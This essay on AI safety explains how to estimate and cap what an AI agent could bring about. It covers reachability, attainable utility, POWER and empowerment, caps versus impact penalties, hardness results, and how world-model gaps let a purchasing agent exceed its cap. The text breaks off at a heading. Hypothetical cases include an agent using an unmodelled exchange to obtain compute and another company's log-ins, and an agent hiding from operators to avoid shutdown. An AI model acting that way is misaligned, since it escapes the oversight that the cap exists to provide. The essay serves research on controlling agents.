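# Estimating what an AI agent could bring about when no model of the world can be trusted

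## What attainable options are, and why measuring them takes a model of the world

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, sending messages, running code or paying for goods, with little human direction between steps. An agent's attainable options are the outcomes it could bring about from its present situation if it tried, whether or not it wants to. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping such systems from doing harm, have proposed limiting these options instead of, or in addition to, limiting an agent's money, computing power or access. Such a limit requires a number that nobody can measure directly, so someone has to estimate what would happen if the agent acted in ways it has not acted so far. Every such estimate relies on a model of the world that may be wrong.

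An early version of the idea appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The paper describes a cleaning robot whose owners might want it to keep its water bucket out of any room with delicate electronics, even when it doesn't plan to use or spill any water. Bringing the bucket into the room does no damage, but it makes damage easier for the robot to cause. The paper similarly contrasts an agent locked in a small room with an agent that has the key. Neither has touched anything outside, but the one with the key could do so within a few steps.

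### Why a limit on holdings may not limit influence

The more familiar way to restrict an agent is to limit what it holds. An operator gives it a spending limit, an allowance of computing time, and log-in rights to some systems but not others. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats resource budgets as an ordinary part of agent design, because any agent pursues its goal under constraints of information, resources, authority and time. These limits are practical because anyone can check them, for example by looking at the record of a bank balance.

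A resource is worth whatever the agent can get for it. The agent can buy computing time with money and use that time to earn money. Control of an email account can lead to control of other accounts, because many services send password resets by email. A conversion route is a sequence of steps like these that turns something the agent holds into another kind of influence.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which an agent can convert some resources into others. The model's world consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent divides its resources among them. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action consumes, preserves or produces resources, and the agent starts the next step with what its actions yielded plus what it left unassigned. Technology is also a resource,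 and holding it gives the agent actions that replace one set of resources with another. Extra resources never hurt the agent, because they can only add to its freedom of action, and they have positive value whenever its best plan includes an action that requires them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that dividing the world into independent regions is not entirely realistic, but the point about conversion does not depend on the regions. An operator who limits one resource in such a world fixes where the agent's conversions start, but does not change the available exchanges, which determine how far those conversions can go.

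Some of what an agent can use never appears on a balance sheet. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, counts permissions among resources, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery, the right to use a trademark, or access to private investments open only to accredited investors. Two agents with equal budgets and different permissions can have very different prospects. The paper still gives a good argument for limiting holdings. Cutting off an agent's computing power ends the agent, so whoever controls that resource has leverage whatever the agent's goals. This argument is much weaker for rationing than for a total cut-off, since an agent with a modest allowance can still trade.

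Computer security has long faced a version of this problem, because a list of the rights a program has now is not enough to determine which rights it could gain later. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro judge an access control system partly by whether it lets people hand out the rights that cooperation needs while limiting how those rights spread.

### State, action, policy, goal and world model

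Researchers use a few terms from reinforcement learning to say exactly what an agent could bring about. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores, called rewards, for what it does. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which might include the money left, the orders outstanding and the accounts open. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, including doing nothing. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state the agent might be in. A *goal* is a condition on the outcome, such as "the parcel arrives by Friday".

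*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) adds a transition function to the states and actions. This function gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. The real transition function describes how the world actually behaves. A *world model* is somebody's version of that function, written by hand or learned from data, and it can differ from the real one.

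The chance that an agent could achieve a goal is the probability of success under the best policy for that goal. Suppose the best way to get a parcel by Friday is to order from a particular shop, which accepts the order with probability 0.95, and the courier then arrives in time with probability 0.95. The chance of getting the parcel by Friday is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9. If another shop offered better odds, the best policy would use that shop instead, and the chance would be higher. When a goal has a score instead of just success or failure, the corresponding quantity is its *attainable utility*, the expected score if the agent pursued that goal as well as possible from now on.

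"As well as possible" is an idealisation. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal agent as a policy that maximises the probability of success for every goal in a set. It also defines a bounded agent, which may fall short of that optimum by a limited failure rate. This limit is guaranteed only for goals up to a certain depth, roughly the number of sub-goals in a task. An estimate can therefore be wrong about the agent as well as about its environment. Carlsmith, in an essay on restricting what AI systems are able to do, takes an agent's options to depend on both its capabilities and its environment. A clumsy program and a gifted negotiator have different options even with the same 100 dollars in the same market.

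*Option value* is a single number that summarises attainable options. The simplest choice is the average chance of success over a set of possible goals, and other formal measures exist. Any such summary loses information. For example, an agent with a 0.4 chance at each of four goals has the same average as an agent with chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0, though few operators would regard the two as equally safe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) goes further and argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks an agent's options.

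None of these quantities can be calculated from a record of the agent's behaviour alone, because the record shows only the path the agent took and not the others it could have taken. A world model is needed to fill in those other paths. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures the power of people rather than of the agent, but it too treats power as the ability to pursue a wide range of goals. One of its methods is backward induction from a given world model, which works out what is achievable at the last step and then moves back one step at a time. A successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), relies on the same inputs, namely the sets of states and actions and the probabilities that connect them. The calculation cannot recover a connection that is missing from those inputs.

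### A purchasing agent with 100 dollars

A small example makes the consequence concrete. The agent, the marketplace and every number in it are inventions.

A company runs a purchasing agent with a budget of 100 dollars. Its operator lets the agent run only while its option value, the average of its chances of achieving each of four goals, is at or below a cap of 0.4. One of the goals is the agent's actual job. The other three are auxiliary goals, used only to measure what the agent could achieve. The operator's world model covers shops, prices and delivery times, but not an online exchange whose members trade shop vouchers for labour, computing time and log-in details. The agent can buy vouchers, since buying things is its job.

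| Goal | Chance according to the model | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| Have office supplies delivered by Friday | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Get a stranger to do a day's work | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Obtain a week of large-scale computing power | 0 | 0.7 |
| Obtain log-in access to another company's systems | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0.275** | **0.725** |

The agent is comfortably under the cap by the model's figures, but in the world it is at nearly twice the cap. The budget is 100 dollars in both columns, so even hourly checks of the budget would not reveal the error. The model's arithmetic is also correct. The whole error comes from leaving out one conversion route that exists in the world.

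A smaller error would also defeat the cap. An average of 0.4 over four goals is a total of 1.6, and the model's figures add up to 1.1, so an underestimate of more than 0.5 in total is enough. If the exchange had dealt only in computing time, and had raised the third goal from 0 to 0.7 without changing the others, the true average would have been 0.45, still over the cap.

### A cap on a level and a penalty on a change

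The operator in the example uses a cap, which forbids option value above a fixed level. Much of the published work uses a penalty instead, which charges the agent for changing something. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form:

reward = task reward − λ × d(state, baseline)

The penalty compares the agent's action with a baseline, usually the result of doing nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily that departure is penalized. Turner and colleagues define the departure as the change in attainable utility. For each auxiliary goal, they take the absolute difference between what the agent could achieve after the action and after doing nothing, then add up these differences.

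The penalty ignores the sign of the change in what the agent could achieve, so it counts gains as well as losses. Suppose doing nothing, the baseline, would lead to the agent's shutdown. Hiding from its operators would then leave the agent able to achieve far more than the baseline would. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, but counting gains makes the penalty for hiding large.

Caps and penalties can give opposite results for the same agent. The purchasing agent's true value is 0.725, which exceeds its cap before it has done anything. The penalty of Turner and colleagues is zero for not acting, so under it the same agent could sit idle indefinitely. The reverse can also happen. A deal could cut the chance of the first goal from 0.9 to 0.2 and raise the chance of the second from 0.2 to 0.9. The average would stay at 0.275, so the deal would make no difference under the cap,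 but the penalty would count both changes of 0.7, for a total of 1.4 before scaling.

A penalty and a cap also depend on the world model in different ways. A penalty uses a difference, so an error that affects both sides equally cancels. If the exchange is just as open to the agent after it acts as after it does nothing, leaving the exchange out of the model barely affects the penalty. A cap uses a level, so the same omission affects it in full. But a penalty needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can cause problems. Turner and colleagues point out that comparing with the starting state penalizes an agent for the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with doing nothing can also go wrong, since Lindner and colleagues note that an agent driving on a motorway would probably crash if it did nothing.

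In theory, a penalty can reproduce a constraint. Lindner and colleagues explain that with the right λ, maximising the penalised reward gives the same solution as maximising the task reward under a fixed limit, and λ is then the Lagrange multiplier of that limit. But the limit applies to the departure from the baseline, so it still doesn't cap the level. The right λ is also hard to find, because a designer who starts with a high value and lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely.

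### The two directions of error

A cap can fail because the estimate is too high or too low. The table shows an estimate that is too low. Swapping its two columns gives the opposite case, in which the model still includes an exchange that closed last year. The model then yields 0.725 for an agent whose true value is 0.275, and the operator switches off a harmless program. The office runs out of paper, somebody complains, and the operator investigates and corrects the model.

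No one complains about an underestimate, because the agent passes its check, the supplies arrive, and the day looks the same as one on which the estimate was right. If anyone ever discovers the error, it may be because the agent has used the exchange, in which case whatever the cap was meant to prevent has already happened.

Let B be the loss from blocking an agent that is under the cap, H the expected damage from passing one that is over it, and p the probability that the agent is over. The expected loss is pH from passing the agent and (1 − p)B from blocking it, so blocking is better whenever p is greater than B/(B + H). If H is 99 times B, the threshold is 1 per cent. The operator of the purchasing agent should then let it run only when at least 99 per cent sure that no exchange of that kind exists, and a reading of 0.275 is not enough by itself to justify that confidence.

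The operator should not simply err on the high side, because a model that credited the agent with every route anyone could imagine would push all four chances towards 1, and no agent would ever pass. Lindner and colleagues describe the same tension in choosing λ, where too small a weight lets side effects through and too large a weight restricts effects that the task requires. Miller and Shapiro describe an analysis in security that was too pessimistic. Earlier work had "proven" that one family of access-control systems could not enforce basic policies such as revoking a right or confining a program, a result they attribute to considering only the arrangement of access rights. That model also left something out, which made programs look harder to contain than Miller and Shapiro believe they are.

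So the operator needs an estimate that is close to the truth, and must take particular care over what it might have missed. People disagree about where to get one. Some think it should come from the agent's own predictions, because an agent can hardly plan to use a route it does not foresee. Others would use a world model that people build separately and that the agent cannot alter. A third group would have outside auditors test what the agent can do and base the estimate on the results. The most sceptical think there is no good source, because routes that nobody has thought of make every estimate unreliable.

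## The numbers that could be capped, and what it takes to compute them

Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate option value. Some count the states an agent can reach. Others measure its best possible score on one goal, its average best score over many goals, or how much information its actions can carry about what happens later.

A smaller version of the purchasing agent, also invented, shows how these measures work. Its world has six states, named after what the agent holds: cash, supplies, vouchers, labour, computing time and log-in details. The agent starts with cash. At each step it can keep what it has or make one trade. It can trade cash for supplies or vouchers, and it can trade vouchers for labour, computing time or log-in details at the online exchange. No other trades exist, and every trade succeeds. The operator's world model contains all six states but not the exchange,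 so in the model the agent can't trade vouchers for anything.

### States within reach

The simplest measure is the number of states the agent can reach. Here it is six, including the state the agent is in, but only three according to the operator's model. Computing it requires only a world model that lists which states can follow which. But the count doesn't account for time or probability. A state 200 steps away counts as much as one that is one step away, and so does a state the agent would reach once in a million attempts.

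Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead score each state by how soon the agent could get there:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps from state x to state y, E is the expected value, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that lowers the scores of states that take more steps to reach. The agent's current state scores 1, and a state it can never reach scores 0. With γ = 0.9, supplies and vouchers score 0.9 each, and the three things on sale at the exchange score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 each. The average over the six states is 0.87. With γ = 1, the formula gives the probability that the agent ever reaches y.

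γ determines how much slow routes count. A state 50 steps away scores 0.005 when γ is 0.9 and 0.61 when γ is 0.99. An operator worried about slow schemes would need the higher γ.

An experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, who wanted to penalize side effects, shows why a measure should cover many states. The simplest penalty depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible step, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In the experiment, a box blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent can take the shortest path and push the box permanently into a corner, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. Neither push is strictly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. With the simple penalty, the agent took the shortest path under every baseline they tried. When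 they instead averaged the loss of reachability over all states, the agent took the longer path almost every time, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

An average over states still depends on how the designer divides up the world. If the model listed 20 kinds of office paper instead of one state called "supplies", the purchasing agent's count would rise from 6 to 25, though the agent would be no more dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. This would help if people could say in advance which states matter.

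### Scores on one goal and on many

Attainable utility replaces "can the agent get there?" with "how well could it do?". For a goal that gives the reward r(s) in each state s, it is

V(s) = max over policies of E[r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is the present state and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. Suppose the goal gives one point for every step on which the purchasing agent holds computing time, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to buy vouchers, trade them and then keep the computing time. The first point arrives after two steps, so the total is 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 8.1. An agent that held computing time from the start would get 10. In the operator's model the figure is 0.

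Multiplying 8.1 by 1 − γ gives 0.81, the same as the discounted reachability of that state. Reachability is in effect attainable utility for the goal of getting to a state and staying there. It doesn't account for expense, even if the only way into the state is ruinously expensive, whereas other goals can subtract it. But computing attainable utility for those goals requires a world model that gives the probability of every transition, and somebody has to score every state.

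In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues penalise changes in this quantity and show that an agent can learn it without an explicit world model. After each step, the agent adjusts a stored estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of its best next action. The table of estimates replaces a world model, but it reflects only the moves the agent has made.

One goal is a narrow basis for a cap. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start their measure of power from the average of V(s) over a probability distribution of reward functions. They then correct two faults. The plain average credits the agent for the state it is already in, over which it has no control, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Their corrected measure is

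POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where R is a reward function drawn from the distribution and V(s) is the best the agent could do under it.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and let γ approach 1. The agent can then go to the best state within reach and stay there. The expected value of the best of n such numbers is n/(n + 1), so an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, and an agent free to settle in either of two has 2/3. Turner and colleagues also work out a case in between, where the agent can remain in one state but can visit its neighbour only on every other step, and its POWER is 7/12. The purchasing agent can settle in any of six states, so its POWER is 6/7, or 0.86. Under the operator's model, it is 3/4.

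POWER rises little when an agent that already has many options gains more. Going from 100 reachable states to 200 raises it only from 0.990 to 0.995, so a cap for such an agent would have to be very precise.

When γ is close to 1, POWER also changes little if an agent takes a step that it can undo in one step, which suits a cap. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent standing next to a key that it can pick up and put back therefore has almost the same POWER as one holding the key, though the two would differ greatly under a limit on holdings.

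A state's POWER depends on which goals go into the average. A distribution that rewards only being switched off gives the highest POWER to the state of being switched off. To avoid relying on a single distribution, Turner and colleagues consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If one state's options include a copy of another's, the state with more options has higher POWER in at least as many of these cases as it has lower POWER. This supports the claim that keeping options open usually brings power. It is less useful to an operator with a cap, who needs a value for POWER and therefore has to choose one distribution and defend it.

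### Information from actions to outcomes

Empowerment does without goals altogether. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's actions as a message that the agent sends into the world and its later sensor readings as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel in bits:

empowerment = max over p(A) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

A is a sequence of n actions, p(A) is a probability distribution over such sequences, and S is the sensor reading n steps later. H(S) is the uncertainty about S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. An agent whose actions make no difference to S has zero empowerment.

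In a world without chance, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their introduction, *Empowerment*. The actions determine the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero, and H(S) is largest when every reachable state is equally likely. A proof in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) reaches this maximum by choosing one action sequence for each reachable state and giving these sequences equal probability. The purchasing agent can reach six states in two steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The operator's model gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Doubling the number of reachable states adds one bit.

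Empowerment differs from a count of reachable results because it accounts for chance. Suppose an agent has two actions with different intended results, and each action produces its intended result nine times in ten and the other result otherwise. The agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits, whereas it would be 1 bit if the actions always worked. If each action produced either result with equal probability, empowerment would be zero, although both results would still be reachable.

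Computing an agent's empowerment requires a world model that gives the probability of each outcome for every sequence of actions. Observers can also estimate these probabilities from the agent's recorded behaviour. Salge and colleagues warn that a flaw in the agent's world model skews the result, so the agent computes only an approximation of its own empowerment.

Empowerment is awkward as a safety limit partly because Klyubin and colleagues define control by what the agent itself can perceive. By that definition, an agent that can empty a stranger's bank account but never see the result gains no empowerment from that ability. An auditor could correct this by letting S stand for the state of the stranger's account.

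Most calculations also fix the whole sequence of actions in advance, whereas real agents read the reply to one email before they write the next. Salge and colleagues cite an example in which such feedback increases empowerment. They expect the difference to be small in most scenarios, but it makes the fixed-sequence figure too low, so an agent could exceed a cap without the calculation showing it.

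Empowerment also doesn't measure which states the agent can reach. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which could leave the agent's empowerment unchanged.

The table shows what each measure requires and how far the missing exchange distorts it.

| Measure | What somebody has to supply | Without the exchange | With the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
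| Number of reachable states | Which states can follow which | 3 | 6 |
| Average discounted reachability, γ = 0.9 | Probabilities of transitions | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Attainable utility for computing time, times 1 − γ | Probabilities and a score for each state | 0 | 0.81 |
| POWER, uniform rewards, γ close to 1 | Probabilities and a distribution of scores | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Empowerment over two steps | Probabilities of outcomes for every action sequence | 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits |

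One omission halves the count, reduces the single-goal score to zero and lowers POWER by only an eighth. Adding a 15 per cent safety margin to every estimate would have covered the error in POWER but not the errors in the other two. The smaller error doesn't make POWER a safer measure, because the agent can get the same log-in details whichever scale is used.

### Why power does not put every situation in order

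All of these measures assign a number to every situation, so any two situations can be compared. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that some of these comparisons have no answer that holds for agents in general. It represents a situation by the set of lotteries an agent could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

Two situations are easy to compare when one offers every lottery the other does and more, because it then gives at least as much power by any reasonable standard. An agent with extra free information is in this position, because it can always ignore the information. But according to the paper, real choices are rarely like this, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

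The proof that no complete ranking exists compares two kinds of influence, shown here with four possible outcomes. An agent with a veto can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. An agent with a push can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. If an agent finds three of the outcomes perfect and one worthless, the veto is better. It guarantees a perfect outcome, for an expected score of 1, while the push leaves a 1/6 chance of the worthless one, for an expected score of 5/6. But if only one outcome is any good to the agent, the push is better, because it gives a 1/2 chance of that outcome and the veto gives only 1/3.

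Which position is more powerful therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Under the paper's criterion for a ranking, an agent with randomly generated goals must never be more likely to choose the lower-ranked position. This must hold for every method of generating goals that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no set of preferences in advance. Some of these methods mostly produce agents that are easy to please and others mostly produce agents that are hard to please, so no ranking of the veto and the push works for all of them.

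An operator can still choose a distribution of goals and calculate the expected score. If the four outcomes have independent random values between 0 and 1, that score is exactly 0.6 with either the veto or the push. The paper also considers a measure that takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to that set, and averages the results. The two positions are equal on this measure too. But an operator who fears one particular outcome would not regard them as equal, since the push can make it happen with probability 1/2 and the veto with at most 1/3.

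Capping the agent's chance of achieving each dangerous goal separately would avoid this problem, if the operator could list those goals. The problem also shrinks at the extreme, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goals.

### Backward induction and the number of states

All of the measures that use a best policy need a way to find one. The standard method is backward induction. Suppose the purchasing agent has three steps in which to obtain computing time. Change the exchange so that a trade for computing time succeeds with probability 0.7, and the agent keeps its vouchers if it fails. Let W(k, s) be the best chance of success from state s with k steps left. Then

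W(k, s) = max over actions a of the sum over next states z of p(z | s, a) × W(k − 1, z)

| Steps left | Cash | Vouchers | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.973 | 1 |

With no steps left, the agent has succeeded only if it already holds computing time. With one step left, an agent with vouchers can try the exchange once, while an agent with cash is too late. With two steps left, an agent with vouchers can try again if the first attempt fails, so its chance of success is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. An agent with cash can use its first step to buy vouchers, so its chance is the same as the voucher holder's one row earlier, which is 0.91 with three steps left. If the exchange is missing from the model, every figure in the first two columns is 0.

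Backward induction doesn't have to list complete plans, because each row depends only on the row before it. An agent with five actions has 9,765,625 possible sequences of ten actions, but backward induction covers those ten steps in ten passes over the states.

The difficulty is the number of states. A situation is usually described by separate facts, such as whether the agent has a certain password or whether a certain order has arrived. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A hundred facts, which is not many for an agent with an email account, give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that handled a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them once.

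Each measure requires further computation. To calculate average reachability, Krakovna and colleagues compare all pairs of states, about a million pairs for 10 facts and a trillion for 20. They say the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds, the small grid-based environments in their experiments, and suggest using a set of representative states. Computing POWER requires finding a separate best policy for every reward function in the distribution. An estimate from 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions takes 1,000 runs of backward induction, and its standard error is at most 0.016 if scores lie between 0 and 1.

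The difficulty in computing empowerment is instead the number of action sequences. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that this number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, which soon makes exact calculation infeasible. In a grid where an agent can move in four directions or stand still, however, the 9,765,625 sequences of ten actions lead to at most 221 squares. If the outcomes of actions aren't random, a program can avoid trying every sequence by keeping a list of the squares reached so far and extending it one step at a time.

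That shortcut doesn't work when results depend partly on chance. The usual method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving every sequence some probability. It raises the probability of sequences whose results stand out from the average and repeats this until the figure settles. Salge and colleagues point out that the algorithm can never raise a probability that starts at zero, so a sequence left out at the start stays out.

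### What the hardness results establish

For some worlds, a cleverer method can avoid going through all the states, but there is good reason to think that no method can do so for every world. Suppose an agent must fill in a form with 100 yes-or-no boxes, and 400 officials must all approve it. Each official cares about three boxes and approves if at least one of them has the answer he prefers. A full description of this world takes only a few pages, but there are 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to fill in the form. The agent's chance of success is 1 if some way of filling in the form satisfies every official, and 0 otherwise.

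Finding out whether a good form exists is a case of the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a proposed form in moments, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a good form, or shows that there is none, in every case. A method that quickly computed the attainable options from any compact description of a world would solve this problem quickly too. There are also worlds with compact descriptions in which even the shortest plan is too long to carry out. If 100 switches work as a binary counter that moves up by one at each step, going from all off to all on takes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps.

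Hidden information makes the agent's best chance hard to compute even in small worlds. Suppose only one of the 400 officials, picked at random, will judge the form, and the agent can't find out which. A state consists of the official, the number of boxes filled in, and whether any answer has satisfied him yet. That makes 2 × 400 × 101 = 80,800 states, few enough for an ordinary computer. If the agent could see the official, it would give him an answer he likes, and backward induction would quickly return a chance of 1. Since it can't, its best chance is 1 only if some form satisfies all 400 officials, and whether such a form exists is the same hard question as before.

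A result from computer security goes further. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that it is undecidable whether a user or program could ever acquire a particular right to a particular object, such as permission to read a file, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every system. This is in effect a question about attainable options in a world that consists only of permissions. In their model, programs can create new users and files without limit, so the table of permissions can act as a computer's memory. Someone can therefore set up a system in which the right appears only if a certain program eventually stops, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will stop.

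The same paper showed that an algorithm can answer the question in restricted cases, such as a system in which each command makes a single change to the table. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in a proof about that case and supplied a corrected proof. They also question whether the 1976 definition of safety is the right one. The general problem is still undecidable.

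These worst-case results rule out, or make very unlikely, a tool that accepts any system and always returns the right answer in reasonable time. A particular agent's options may still be easy to work out. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a textbook on computer security, notes that in the same year, 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. The people who build an agent's surroundings can sometimes choose one of the easy cases, for instance by limiting which commands pass on permissions, but nobody can do that for a whole marketplace.

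An operator may also need less than the exact answer. With one hidden official, a form filled in by tossing coins satisfies him with probability 7/8, because he rejects it only if all three of his boxes are wrong. The agent's best chance is therefore between 0.875 and 1. An operator whose cap is 0.5 can tell that it is exceeded without solving the hard part of the problem.

The operator can take some comfort in the fact that the agent faces the same difficulty. A form that would satisfy all 400 officials is no use to an agent that can't find it. But the agent needs only one route, which it might find by luck or hear about from somebody, while an operator who wants to be sure has to rule out every route.

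### Lower bounds from search and upper bounds from relaxation

In large worlds the exact figure usually can't be computed, so it has to be approximated. One way is to search for good plans. If a search finds a plan that obtains computing time with probability 0.7, the agent's attainable probability is at least 0.7, however poor the search was, because the best policy does at least as well as that plan. A search that finds no good plan doesn't give an upper bound, because it may have missed one.

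*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes situations in which an agent can reach a region with many states only by starting with very specific actions, like someone who has to cross a bridge. Suppose there are 60 states on the near side and 4,000 on the far side, and crossing takes one exact sequence of ten actions, with five possible actions at each step. A million random attempts have about a one in ten chance of crossing the bridge. If none of them crosses, the estimate is 5.9 bits, while the true figure is about 12.

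In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues approximate reachability in a similar way. Their program starts by treating every state as unreachable from every other and adds connections only when the agent makes the corresponding moves. In a world without chance, which their update assumes, this can only underestimate what the agent could reach. If moves sometimes succeeded by luck, the program would record a lucky move as reliable, and the estimate could be too high.

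A cap needs a guarantee that the agent's options are no greater than some figure. One way to get this is to relax the world model by removing obstacles, so that the agent can do everything it could before and more. The best policy in the relaxed model is at least as good as the best policy in the original, so its value is an upper bound for the original. Relaxed problems can also be much easier to solve. Suppose facts never stop being true once they become true, so that an agent still has its money after spending it. A program can then keep adding facts until nothing new appears, which takes at most 100 rounds if there are 100 facts.

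Relaxation overestimates what agents can do. Suppose an agent has 100 dollars, and it can buy supplies for 60, a day's labour for 70 or computing time for 80. The operator uses six goals, one for each item and one for each pair. The agent can afford any one item but no pair, so its average chance of reaching a goal is 3/6 = 0.5. The relaxed calculation assumes that the money never runs out, so the agent can buy every pair and the average is 1. If the cap were 0.6, an operator who relied on the relaxed figure would switch off the agent even though its true average is under the cap.

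Keeping the budget in the model and relaxing something else would lower the bound, but each restored restriction makes the calculation harder. At the other extreme, Turner and colleagues prove that POWER never exceeds the expected reward of the best state in the world. An agent reaches that ceiling if it can get to every state in a single step and stay there. With uniformly distributed rewards and 1,024 states, the ceiling is 0.999. This is a correct upper bound for any agent in that world, but if it were used as the estimate, every agent would fail a cap set below 0.999.

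The agent can run if the upper bound is below the cap, and it can't if the lower bound is above the cap. When the cap lies between the two bounds, as in the 100-dollar example, more computing may narrow the gap, or the operator has to weigh the two kinds of error against each other.

Both bounds also apply only to options in the model. A plan that relies on an exchange that closed last year doesn't show what the agent can really do. The problem is worse for upper bounds, because it affects the guarantee that a cap depends on. If the operator of the six-state agent relaxed the model by making money unlimited, the estimate for computing time would still be zero, because extra money doesn't add a trade that the model lacks. A relaxed model gives an upper bound for the real world only if it allows every route that the real world allows. Even a model in which every state leads to every other would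 cover only the states that it lists.

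## The view that the agent's own predictions are enough

Alexander Turner's *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalizes changes in attainable utility, measured by what the agent itself expects to be able to achieve. The penalty depends only on the routes in the agent's own model, so that model does not have to contain every real route. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the aim as smart agents that have limited impact and do not seek power on their own, even though nobody has fully solved how to align them with human interests.

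### The penalty, term by term

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues give an agent in state s the following reward for action a:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

SCALE(s) = sum over auxiliary goals i of Qᵢ(s, nothing)

R is the main reward, for a job the designers may have specified badly. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s. PENALTY is divided by SCALE because the units of the auxiliary scores are arbitrary. Doubling all the scores would double PENALTY, and the division cancels this.

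This version of the purchasing agent example uses invented numbers and assumes that the agent now knows about the online exchange. If it does nothing, its chances on the three auxiliary goals are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so SCALE is 2. Buying some paper leaves it with less money and lowers the chances to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. PENALTY is then 0.2, and with λ = 0.67 the deduction is 0.067, which is small compared with the reward of 1 for delivering the supplies. Taking out a loan would raise the chances to 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9. PENALTY would then be 0.8 and the deduction 0.27, so the agent would gain from the loan only if it added more than 0.27 to the main reward.

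The baseline is doing nothing at the current step. Turner and colleagues also considered a baseline in which the agent had never acted. Under that baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt would have a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing step by step removes this incentive, but it can also remove the incentive to prevent damage that the agent's earlier actions would cause. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host, Daniel Filan, asked Turner about an example from a paper by Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will wreck the room unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a wrecked room, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalized. Turner replied that he did not yet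 know a clean solution.

Filan also asked why the penalty measures the agent's abilities, when people mind side effects because of what they themselves lose. Turner gave a largely practical answer, that it is hard to write down everything a person could do, while the designers already know the agent's actions. As long as people can still correct the agent, its ability to do the right thing also somewhat limits what they can lose. The agent's abilities are a rough substitute for people's (he mentions a robot that can drink more coffee per minute than its owner), but they suit an operator with a cap, who wants a figure for the agent's options anyway.

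### No free attainable utility

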